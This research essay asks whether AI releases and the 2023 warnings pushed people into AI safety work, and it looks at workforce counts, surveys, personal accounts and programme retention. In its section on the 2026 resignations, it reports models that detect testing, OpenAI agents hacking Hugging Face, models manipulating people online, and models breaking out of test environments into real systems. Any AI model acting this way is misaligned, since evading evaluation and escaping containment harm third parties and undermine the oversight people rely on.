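The question could have missed a real change, though, because it asks about priority relative to the current level, and governments and companies were paying more attention to safety by late 2023. A researcher who still answered "more" may have wanted a good deal more than in 2022. Combining "more" and "much more" also hides any shift from one answer to the other. The same researchers did change their forecasts. The date by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) reports that Grace, who leads the series, wrote in July 2025 that results from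 a 2024 round should be out soon.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 4,260 researchers, who were asked in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named alignment and control, while 11 per cent named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them for probabilities of extinction. The two sets of results are compatible, since someone can want more safety research without regarding extinction as the main danger. But the 3 per cent are probably the better guide to who might move into AI safety, because few people give up a career over something that isn't their main worry.

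Even so, researchers' opinions are a poor guide to whether they work in AI safety. O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from 165,226 people who had written AI papers since 2020. Three per cent of that group is about 5,000 people, more than four times the entire AI safety workforce in 2025 by the best available count. Most people with that worry evidently work in other fields. Some may not know that AI safety exists as a field. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* also describes interviews with nearly 100 AI researchers in early 2022, in which only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment. A release could change thousands of people's minds, but salaries, family commitments and a shortage of places could keep nearly all of them in their current jobs.

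### Did the workforce grow faster after 2022?

The best available counts are Stephen McAleese's. In 2022, McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one) worked on technical AI safety research and about 100 on other work, such as policy and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives figures of about 600 and 500. The total grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or 40 per cent a year. Technical work grew by 26 per cent a year and other work by 71 per cent.

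McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical workers in 2025, 120 fewer than the 604 on the new list. Part of that difference reflects better searching rather than faster growth, because the new list includes organisations that the old one missed, some of which existed well before ChatGPT.

McAleese's list gives each organisation's founding year and its number of staff in 2025. The table uses these figures to estimate staff numbers in earlier years under different assumptions.

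| Who counts, and how | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth, 2019–22 | Yearly growth, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, each organisation always at its latest size | 134 | 386 | 604 | 42% | 16% |
| Technical, each organisation growing steadily from one person | about 65 | about 160 | 604 | 35% | 56% |
| Non-technical, each organisation always at its latest size | 212 | 294 | 489 | 12% | 18% |
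| Non-technical, same method, without three new government bodies | 212 | 294 | 404 | 12% | 11% |

On the first assumption, which McAleese used, technical growth slowed sharply after 2022. But this method counts Anthropic's 40 safety researchers from 2021, when the company was founded, so anyone it hired because of ChatGPT appears in the figures before ChatGPT existed. McAleese agreed that it might be more realistic to start each organisation with one person and let it grow steadily. Under that method, growth sped up sharply, but the bias runs the other way, because organisations founded in 2022 have one person each that year, while those founded in 2025 appear at full size. The list has no year-by-year staff figures, so it can't show whether technical growth sped up or slowed down.

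For non-technical work, growth rose from 12 to 18 per cent a year, even on the assumption that hides hiring within organisations. The British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US government's AI standards centre account for all of that acceleration. Together they have 135 people on McAleese's two lists, about an eighth of the 2025 workforce. Even if ChatGPT and GPT-4 pushed governments to set up these bodies, the people who took the jobs may not have felt any sudden alarm.

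The headcounts are rough estimates. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made an "intuitive guess" for each organisation. One reader found Apart Research listed twice, with 10 and 40 people; it now appears once, with 30. Another noticed that McAleese keeps raising the estimates for past years and suggested that the current figure might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. Missing the same proportion every year would leave the growth rates unchanged, but new organisations are probably easier to miss. The count also stops in September 2025, as McAleese explained in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Missing new organisations and stopping in September would both make growth since 2022 look slower than it was.

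Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, used a much rougher estimate of 2026 staffing at AI companies to conclude that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Fellowships were on course to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people that year, about twice McAleese's count of the whole 2025 workforce. The total could soon depend more on whether fellows on three-month stipends are counted as workers than on any model release.

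Staff lists also miss many people who study safety in ordinary university departments, but conference papers capture some of them. A language model sorted papers from the three leading machine-learning conferences by title and abstract, and identified 9 on AI safety in 2019, 48 in 2022 and 744 in 2025. The count grew by about 75 per cent a year before 2022 and 150 per cent a year afterwards. Safety's share of all accepted papers also grew faster after 2022, so the conferences' expansion doesn't explain the acceleration. The largest proportional jump, from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024, came at about the time when work begun after ChatGPT and GPT-4 should have been published.

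The clearest acceleration in any of the counts is in research on robustness, defences, capability control and threats. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that this research grew from 18 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 per cent in 2025, while theoretical work on the foundations of agency fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. This growth does not necessarily reflect career changes, because it includes work such as attacking chat models to find their weaknesses and building safeguards for them, which security and language researchers can take up without leaving their laboratories. By 2026, only about one safety paper in six had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder. Many researchers might have taken up chat models as a new subject without any alarm about where AI was heading.

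### A question that would settle the matter

Programmes should survey all applicants before deciding whom to admit, so that the survey covers people who are later rejected or leave. They would need to promise applicants that selectors won't see their replies. The core question could be: "In which month did you decide to look for work in AI safety, and what, if anything, happened shortly before that led you to decide then?" Applicants should first answer in their own words, and could then choose from a list that includes a named model release, a public warning, an incident, a person, a book, a course, a lost job, an offer of money and "nothing in particular".

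Surveys need a second question to separate new entrants from people who moved sooner than planned or came from another cause: "If that had not happened, what would you be doing now?" The choices would be applying anyway, planning to apply later, working on a different cause, or staying in the previous career. People are bad at judging what they would otherwise have done, so the best check is a record of their plans from before the breakthrough. A programme could ask a fixed group of students and machine-learning researchers about their career plans every three months, then compare the answers from before and after the next major release. Asking the same people a year or two later whether they had changed jobs would show whether changes in plans were followed by career switches.

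Mathematicians have shown that such a survey can be done quickly. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) surveyed more than 260 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in September and early October 2026. The Navier–Stokes result came out while the organisers were preparing to send the first questionnaire. They describe the survey as an informal temperature check, and it can't show what the result changed because there was no earlier round to compare it with.

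If 10 per cent of applicants normally named a model release and 20 per cent did after a shock, about 200 answers from each round would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. MATS alone receives several times that many applications in a round.

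## What people who switched say moved them

Until someone runs a survey like that, the best evidence about motives comes from people who have explained their own moves. Ten accounts are detailed enough to compare. The people in them range from Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI, to a newcomer who set out a career plan on a personal blog. Seven of the ten gave their reasons at some length in their own words. For the other three, most of the detail comes from journalists or a reference wiki.

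### Bengio's route from ChatGPT to LawZero

Bengio has told his story several times, and his switch sounds more sudden in the later versions. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, October 2026), he told researchers at AI companies that he had long been unable to face the idea that his life's work could do harm. When ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much", and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks of AI.

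In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, Yoshua Bengio recalled that he first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He took the incoherent answers he found as a sign that AI was still a long way from deliberate reasoning. Over the next month or two he grew more impressed, and his concern grew gradually through the winter and spring. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, based on an interview that same August, his first reaction was "visceral", but he still needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

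In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the reasoning but thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he still felt good about his work. ChatGPT made him think the danger might arrive sooner.

GPT-4 also influenced Bengio. It was visibly better at reasoning, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that might supply the kind of reasoning the models still lacked. If it could, human-level AI might be close, so he cut his estimate of when it would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. Few other people who tried ChatGPT had their own method for supplying the missing reasoning,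 so it gave most of them less cause for alarm.

Bengio signed the pause letter at the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. He began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. By August he had testified to the US Senate, and in his next post he proposed an international network of laboratories working on AI for the public good. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that over the following year he had numerous debates, many with his friend Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, and learned much more about the field. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. By October 2026 the Canadian and German governments had committed more than $200 million to its work.

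Bengio took his first public stand four months after ChatGPT's release, but his new organisation, LawZero, took more than two years. Matching new organisations to model releases by date would therefore miss the link between LawZero and ChatGPT. Bengio also had earlier experience in the area, having led an international working group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022.

The 2023 account is probably the better guide to how quickly he changed his mind. He wrote it within nine months of ChatGPT's release, and it includes his unflattering early dismissal of the program. The 2026 account is part of an appeal for researchers to leave their companies, in which he told them that LawZero and groups like it lacked "people like you". A story of a sudden decision suits that appeal better than one of a winter spent in doubt. Both accounts begin with ChatGPT, so it is fairly certain that it contributed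 to his change of direction.

### Other people who name a model

GPT-3 is the earliest release that anyone in the group names. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that after it came out in 2020, he and his colleagues judged that the principle behind it could be taken much further, so they expected AI to improve far faster than before. They started briefing US officials and founded a small firm, Gladstone AI, in 2021. Shortly before ChatGPT's release, they won a State Department contract for a report on AI risk.

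Harris was well placed to notice GPT-3. According to Penguin Random House's *Jeremie Harris*, he was a physicist whose first company ran a marketplace for mentoring in AI, and he told GZERO that he had friends at OpenAI. He gave the interview in 2024, knowing what had followed GPT-3, and his firm earns its money by advising governments about AI, so he had reasons to present himself as far-sighted. The dates support his account, however, because a firm founded in 2021 can't have been a response to ChatGPT. His case also suggests looking for GPT-3's effects in what people started themselves, since there were hardly any programmes to apply to at the time.

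Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, switched within months of ChatGPT's release. WIRED's *SAFETY FIRST* reports that the release made him worry about the future of humanity, and that he then saw chatbots improve and people such as Geoffrey Hinton give warnings. In spring 2023 he stopped going to work at the database company he co-owned, and he founded PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI.

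His switch may have been less sudden than it sounds. Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, introduced him as someone who had spent several years reading about AI safety before he founded PauseAI, while WIRED mentioned only that he had been interested in AI for a couple of years. The podcast also introduced him as the current chief executive of a software firm. He co-owned the firm, so he could stop going to the office without resigning, which made a quick move easier for him than it would be for most employees.

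Maxime Fournes also had some freedom to change careers. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, he took a sabbatical from machine-learning engineering because he was worried about AI after the 2022 release of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. He joined PauseAI in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out, then led its French branch and later the global organisation.

Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is the best-known move of the period and one of the hardest to attribute to a particular cause. He resigned so that he could speak freely, but that doesn't explain what had alarmed him. According to Bengio's 2023 essay, Hinton argued in a Cambridge lecture that month that digital computers can share what they learn many orders of magnitude faster than people can by talking, so machines built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass it. This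 argument is about hardware and doesn't depend on any particular release. WIRED reported that Hinton gave interviews around the world after leaving, so his move probably mattered more as a warning to others than as an addition to the workforce.

### Two slower moves

Alex Irpan moved from Google DeepMind's robotics team to its AI safety team in summer 2024. Irpan's blog post about the move begins with "boring personal reasons". After eight years in robotics, Irpan had been on the team longer than the last three managers and wanted a change. The idea had first come up about three years earlier, before ChatGPT existed. Then Irpan's team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a puzzle contest whose winners have to write the next one. Writing it took all of 2022, and recovering took much of 2023.

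Irpan's other reasons were mostly about research. Irpan preferred reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but robotics had largely turned to methods that imitate people. Software agents also seemed likely to work before robots did. AI safety had looked too theoretical to matter in the early 2010s, but by 2024 it included plenty of practical work that suited Irpan's skills. Irpan put the chance that AI would "wreck everything" at around 2 per cent and thought that was high enough to deserve attention.

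Irpan used to believe that the best thing for safety would be to get AI products to customers while the stakes were low, because companies would learn from the mistakes. ChatGPT was a test of that idea, and Irpan was disappointed that more safety research didn't follow. If Irpan had to pick a single trigger in a survey, "ChatGPT" would be a defensible answer, but it would leave out the boredom, the puzzle contest and the growth of practical safety research.

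In *My thoughts on AI and personal future plan*, Wang describes starting to study AI safety in May 2023 and planning, about four months later, to become a research engineer in the field. The main influence mentioned is *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, from which Wang took a figure of about 10 per cent for the risk from misaligned AI this century. Wang also discussed how AI training can produce unintended goals, and cited chatbots that users had tricked into being rude as a sign that developers couldn't fully control them. Wang did not name any AI release as the reason for starting.

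Hinton's departure and the extinction statement also came in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. Wang mentioned none of these events, though an analyst working only from dates would probably credit one of them with Wang's interest. They could still have played a part, because a person may pick up a book when AI is in the news, take an argument from it, and later remember only the argument.

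### What the warnings of 2023 added

The pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of that May could have moved people by alerting them to a danger they hadn't considered, or by making it respectable to act on a worry they already had.

The best evidence on the pause letter comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), by two MIT students who emailed 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Signatories more often worried about misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power, and they signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

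These people worked on or around AI, so they had little to learn about it from the letter. Struckman and Kupiec don't report anyone changing jobs because of the letter. The closest case is Alessandro Perilli, who had left a senior automation post at the software company Red Hat and was writing a newsletter about AI's effect on employment. But he left about two months before the letter came out, and his newsletter is not AI safety work in the sense used here. Only about a quarter of those contacted took part, and the most committed signatories were probably the most likely to reply, which should have made career changes easier to find.

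The number of signatures is also weak evidence of career switches. McAleese's estimates imply that the AI safety workforce grew by about 700 people between 2022 and 2025. Even if all 700 had signed the pause letter, they would make up only about 2 per cent of its 31,810 signatories. Turnover and undercounting could raise that figure somewhat, but nearly everyone who signed must have stayed in their existing line of work.

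There is more evidence that the warnings made the worry respectable. Bengio signed the pause letter after his own concern had grown. Peter Reiner, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. An article by Barten and Meindertsma opened by declaring that AI's existential risks were now widely recognised, and cited the extinction statement as support. A statement with such prominent signatories is useful to someone who has to explain to an employer or family why they are leaving a normal job. But none of these examples shows that anyone would have stayed in their job without that support.

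Holly Elmore's case fits neither explanation. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she said she had come across AI safety through effective altruism over the previous ten years but didn't work on it until April 2023, after the pause letter. Polls then showed what she called "wild support" for regulating AI. In a comment on her own blog, she wrote that she took the word "pause" from the letter and was "very inspired" by the polls. She left her think tank job and founded PauseAI US. In *Holly Elmore*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the letter, she said that after the letter she saw an approach nobody was trying.

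Elmore already knew about the danger and had spent a decade among people who took it seriously. Her view of public opinion changed, and therefore so did her view of what a campaign could achieve. This is the clearest case of a warning statement moving someone's career. However, the Future of Life Institute now helps to fund PauseAI US, so neither side has much reason to play down the letter's importance.

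Dates alone can't separate the letter's effect from GPT-4's. The letter is dated eight days after GPT-4's release, so anyone who changed course in April had been exposed to both. Struckman and Kupiec also report that the Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of researchers and collected their signatures weeks before publication, so some of the people best placed to act knew about the letter before the public did.

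A better way to separate the letter's effect from the models' is to ask which beliefs changed. A model release should mainly affect how capable people think AI is and how soon they expect it to become dangerous, while a public letter should mainly affect whether they think others agree and something can be done. By that test, Bengio responded to the models and Elmore to the letter. The two effects still overlap, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 presumably helped produce the poll results that encouraged Elmore.

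It is harder to judge whether the warnings informed people who had never thought about AI risk. None of the ten describes learning of the danger from a statement, but nearly all of them worked in technology or had known about AI risk for years. A teacher or civil servant who first heard of it in May 2023 would have needed a long time to reach a position that anyone would interview them about.

### The 2026 resignations

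Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. In his announcement he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, the announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day.

Coxon cited all three kinds of reason: capabilities, incidents and company conduct. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) quotes posts in which he predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and wrote that progress was not slowing. He told Mills that recent security incidents at AI companies had made the danger evident. But his breaking point was that models were becoming harder to monitor while the companies faced growing pressure to win.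 He said models could now detect when someone was testing them and reasoned about it.

Coxon's complaint about conduct was mostly a prediction. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He had been willing to join Anthropic only four months earlier, in about May. The security incidents became public during those four months and may have helped change his mind, although he didn't single them out as the cause. He also gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested two months later, which is good evidence that he was sincere but doesn't show which of his reasons was decisive.

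About ten days before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety. Benton wanted companies to slow the pace of progress, but thought the political will for this was unlikely while the public couldn't see what was happening inside them. Working for an outside assessor was a way to help the public see it.

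Benton's evidence included an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also manipulated people on the internet. According to MPR News, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems, and both paused some evaluations. Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck, and expected much worse if nothing changed.

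Axios was covering the Hugging Face breach by 20 July, less than six weeks before Benton left, so the breach could have triggered the departure. But Benton used it to illustrate what competition leads to, alongside the speed of progress and the companies' secrecy. Bengio used the recent loss of control over AI agents similarly in his October appeal. So the incidents strengthened the case for leaving, but neither Coxon nor Benton presented them as the only reason.

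People who work at AI companies may also be surprised by new AI capabilities earlier than everyone else, because those who train models can see what the models do months before the public can. A public release date would therefore be the wrong starting point for timing Coxon's decision.

The three resignations together added very little to the AI safety workforce, and less than Irpan's quiet transfer within Google DeepMind did. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. He had been building models, so his departure took someone out of AI development without adding anyone to safety work, unless he later took up campaigning or research. Benton moved from one safety job to another. Mrinank Sharma's departure may even have reduced the total. He led Anthropic's safeguards research until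 February 2026, when he resigned with a warning that the world was in peril and went to study poetry, according to The Frontair View's blog post *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*.

Other people at Anthropic shared Coxon's fears and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with him, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, and admitted that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, had also confirmed some of Coxon's assertions. In a post copied by The Code, Marks said he worked on safety at Anthropic in the hope of making extinction less likely. All of them had seen the same models and heard about the same incidents. They disagreed about where a worried person could do the most good, which seems to explain who left.

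In a *Time* interview that Bengio quoted in his appeal, Coxon described a less hopeful reason for staying. He said many colleagues had accepted that the race would go on and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

### The ten accounts side by side

In the table, a dash marks a point on which the account gives nothing to compare.

| Person | Trigger named | Earlier contact with AI or its risks | Time from trigger to move | Destination | Other reasons |
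|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | GPT-3 | ran an AI company from 2016 | about a year | Gladstone AI | talks with friends at AI companies |
| Bengio | ChatGPT | read Russell's book in 2019 | 4 months to a public stand, over 2 years to a new organisation | LawZero | GPT-4, his own research, a young grandchild |
| Meindertsma | ChatGPT | several years of reading | 3 to 6 months | PauseAI | warnings from Hinton and others |
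| Fournes | GPT-3.5 | machine-learning engineer | about a year | PauseAI | – |
| Hinton | no release | pioneer of neural networks | – | public warnings | freedom to speak |
| Elmore | pause letter and later polls | about ten years | weeks | PauseAI US | an approach nobody was trying |
| Wang | none | began in May 2023 | – | planned a research engineering job | *The Precipice*, alignment arguments |
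| Irpan | no single one | followed the field for years | 3 years from first considering a change | Google DeepMind's safety team | boredom, research taste, ChatGPT's aftermath |
| Coxon | models harder to monitor, pressure to win | 3 years at OpenAI and Anthropic | – | left the industry | security incidents |
| Benton | competition and secrecy | already in AI safety | – | METR | pace of progress, Hugging Face incident |

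Bengio, Meindertsma, Elmore and Irpan had all known about AI risk for years before they acted on it. This fits the idea from career research that shocks accumulate, and suggests that a release or warning mostly moves people already prepared by books, friends or courses. If so, the number who switch after the next shock will depend partly on how many people had already been reading about AI safety.

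The fastest moves were into campaigning. Elmore and Meindertsma started their own organisations, so they didn't need a place on a programme, a research record or an employer's approval. People heading for research took longer. Wang was still choosing a topic after four months, and even Bengio, who was extremely well qualified, needed more than two years to set up a laboratory. Counting applications to a research fellowship would therefore miss much of a shock's early effect, because the people who move at once are starting or joining campaigns.

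### How much such accounts can prove

An honest, detailed account can establish that an event finally led a particular person to switch. Elmore's account is convincing because she had known about AI risk for ten years, changed direction within weeks of the letter and can name the belief that changed. Bengio's is also convincing, because he described the steps soon afterwards. Accounts given long after the event are weaker evidence, as Bengio's two versions suggest.

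Many of these accounts also had a purpose. Bengio and Meindertsma were recruiting, and Harris was describing the origins of a business. Irpan had less to gain from admitting to boredom and a lost year of puzzle-writing, so those details are easy to believe. A warning can affect when people tell their stories. Benton had planned to write about leaving Anthropic "at some point", and did so that week because of Coxon's resignation. The two public explanations appeared within four days and would have looked like a wave to anyone counting statements, although the first resignation hadn't caused the second.

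It is harder to establish what these people would have done without the shock. Meindertsma had read about the subject for years, so a later model might well have moved him, in which case ChatGPT only made him switch sooner. The same is true of Bengio, who already accepted the argument and was in effect waiting for evidence that the danger was near. Irpan might have switched earlier without the puzzle contest. Elmore is the most plausible new entrant, but she came from a think tank and a movement that supports several causes, so her switch may have taken work away from another cause.

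Even a large collection of accounts like these can't show how common sudden switches are, because dramatic stories are much more likely to be published. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entrants switched suddenly after a release and the other 950 moved into the field gradually over several years. If one in five of the sudden switchers told their story publicly, but only one in a hundred of the others did, there would be 10 sudden stories and 9 or 10 gradual ones. A reader would conclude that about half of entrants switched suddenly, when the true figure was 5 per cent.

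## How long people who switch stay in AI safety

No published dataset appears to record both what prompted people to enter AI safety and how long they stayed. Programmes that track former participants haven't broken down the results by what first drew people to the field.

MATS already collects some of the information such a dataset would need. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking*, MATS's summer 2026 application form asked applicants how long they had been engaged with AI safety. Researchers could count back from the answers to find who had started within a few months of a release or warning, then look up those people's jobs a few years later to see who had stayed. So far MATS has used the answers to study which applicants mentors prefer.

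Evidence on retention in AI safety is weak, whatever prompted people to switch. Retention means the share of entrants still doing AI safety work after a stated time, but the best-known figures don't state the time. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with the applicants it turned down. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their results.

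### What MATS reports about its alumni

In an autumn 2025 recruitment post, MATS said that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 graduates were working on AI safety or security, but didn't explain how it got the figure. Those graduates had finished about two years earlier on average, so if all of them had gone straight into the field, roughly 10 per cent would have left each year. For the next round, MATS again gave a figure of about 80 per cent, but this time for all alumni.

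MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gives the newest figure, 75 per cent, again without explaining how it was calculated. The share could have fallen from 80 per cent without anyone leaving the field. MATS counted 446 fellows when it last gave 80 per cent, and 631 participants when it gave 75. If 80 per cent of the first 446 were still in the field, the overall share would fall to 75 per cent if 63 per cent of the other 185 were in it. Some recent participants are students who haven't finished their degrees.

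The most recent figure with a response rate is from early to mid-2024, when MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which was in summer 2023. Replies came from 72 people, or 46 per cent. Of those who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 per cent.

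The survey's response rate was 46 per cent, which implies about 157 alumni. That result is therefore compatible with either heavy losses or few. The true share still in the field was 36 per cent if none of the non-respondents were still in it, and 90 per cent if all of them were.

MATS ran another voluntary survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that the sample is "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and recommends treating the results as an upper limit on what the programme achieves. Alumni who had returned to ordinary software engineering would have had little reason to fill in a form about safety jobs and publications. Most replies also came from recent cohorts, so many respondents had not had much time to leave the field.

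### The cohorts recruited in 2023

The MATS cohorts most relevant to the effect of the 2023 shocks are summer 2023, the first to apply after GPT-4's release, and winter 2023–24, the first to apply after the extinction statement.

In the 2025 survey, 9 of the 10 respondents from summer 2023 worked at an AI safety organisation, as did 9 of the 10 from winter 2023–24, counting those who had stayed on for the extension. Those 18 were among only 20 respondents, from two cohorts totalling about 120 people. Even if the 20 were a random sample, the true share could be between about 68 and 99 per cent. Because they volunteered, it could be lower still.

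The cohort figures may also contain errors. They range from 83 to 100 per cent, but MATS's own summary of the same survey gives the share as "50–80%+". They also show all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension at leading AI companies, although that extension had only just begun.

The figures are less useful because they don't allow a comparison with people who joined before ChatGPT's release. The 2025 breakdown starts with summer 2023 because MATS left out cohorts for which it had no application data. The 2024 survey covered people from before and after the release, but MATS did not publish its results by cohort.

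A smaller follow-up provides more detail on the winter 2023–24 cohort. After the main programme, 50 of its 63 members applied for a four-month extension and 36 got in. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard back from 18 of them:

| Situation in December 2024 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time on AI safety | 11 | 61% |
| Some safety-related work | 4 | 22% |
| No job | 3 | 17% |

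This was about 13 months after they first applied to MATS. Adding the first two rows gives 83 per cent, close to the headline figure of 80 per cent, so the headline figure could depend heavily on how MATS counts people who do only some safety work. The follow-up also left out the 27 members of the cohort who didn't want the extension or failed to get it, and they were probably less likely to have stayed.

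Mentors also rated how strongly members of this cohort cared about reducing AI risk. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85 per cent of fellows scored 6 or more. A 5 meant the person was partly motivated but "would potentially switch focus entirely if it became too personally inconvenient".

These ratings are predictions of how people would behave under pressure, but they were made when there was little. During the programme, the fellows had a stipend, housing, meals and an experienced researcher's attention. Mentors had chosen them partly for their motivation, and anyone hoping for a reference had reason to seem committed. MATS has not published any comparison of the ratings with what people did later.

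Mentors at leading AI companies gave 78 per cent of their fellows a rating of 6 or more, compared with 90 per cent for other mentors. MATS thought the company mentors might have judged more strictly, attracted less committed people, or both. One critic objected that people who had themselves chosen to work at such companies were poorly placed to judge whether someone wanted a job there for the prestige.

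The 15 per cent who scored 5 or less are not necessarily the same people as the 17 per cent who later had no job, since people who care a lot can still fail to get hired. MATS separately asked mentors how strongly they believed each fellow should receive support to continue, and the average answer was 8.1 out of 10. Mentors were judging who deserves funding, and funders may still decline to fund the fellows they approve of.

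### Course graduates, camp participants and grant holders

Other programmes also report high shares of alumni in the field. Thomas-Walters found that the Talos Fellowship reported 70 per cent (58 of 83 people) in an appeal for donations, and LASR Labs reported 90 per cent in recruitment posts. Neither organisation had published a report explaining its figure.

A follow-up of a 2022 introductory alignment course, the forerunner of BlueDot's courses, was more thorough because it didn't rely only on survey replies. The organisers had offered places to 342 people, and judged from the application forms that 18 were already working on AI safety. In 2024 they looked everyone up online and also sent a survey. They concluded that 123 people, or 37 per cent, were working on AI safety roughly full-time.

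That count doesn't include anyone who took a safety job after the course and left before 2024. The organisers subtracted 18 from 123 to get 105 newcomers, which assumes that all of the original 18 had stayed.

Of the 105 people, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied, and 20 had other career plans or none. The organisers believe that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. But ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings of 2023 came after they applied and before the follow-up, so some of the 20 may have entered because of those events. This is one of the few groups in which the effect of such events might be visible, and it would have been easy to ask the 20 what had changed their minds.

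BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. This measures how many people find a role, not how long they keep it. Thomas-Walters pointed out that BlueDot doesn't define such a role or give the number of graduates behind the percentage. A quarter of BlueDot's more than 10,000 alumni would be over 2,500 people, more than twice McAleese's count of the AI safety workforce in 2025, so either the definition is much broader than AI safety work or the percentage doesn't apply to earlier graduates.

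Arb Research traced the publications of 101 people from three online AI Safety Camps for its *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned. Of these people, 21 published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp project. After removing those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, Arb judged that 8 had plausibly changed career direction because of the camp.

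Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps. Of the 24 who replied, 17 worked in AI safety or had a side project in it. That is 71 per cent of respondents but 7 per cent of all 249 participants, and a side project may take up only a few evenings a month. Arb warned that people with extreme views of the camp were more likely to reply, and it disclosed that its directors were former participants.

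People who change career with a grant should be easier to track, since the funder knows who received the money and when it ran out. Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) *Career Development and Transition Funding* supports people at any career stage who want to move into work on global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published how many recipients were still doing such work a few years later.

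Coefficient Giving's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes surveys in which people listed the four most important influences on their careers. In 2023, 60 per cent named a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving supported. But the respondents were staff at AI companies and AI organisations, along with promising people early in their careers, so the survey would have missed most people who had tried AI safety and given up.

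Better unpublished data may exist. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and that MATS was preparing a new analysis of its own. Coefficient Giving has said that applicants to its recent call for career programmes monitored their results in very different ways, and that it might help to set clearer standards.

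### Why people leave

People in AI safety often change jobs, and most of these moves are within the field. Thomas Larsen took part in MATS in 2022, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He has stayed in the field throughout, although employment records would show two departures.

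Some people stay in AI safety by moving from one temporary position to another. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* covers more than 600 people who listed one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn, 11 per cent of whom had gone on to another fellowship. These repeat fellows count as retained, though they may still be looking for a permanent job.

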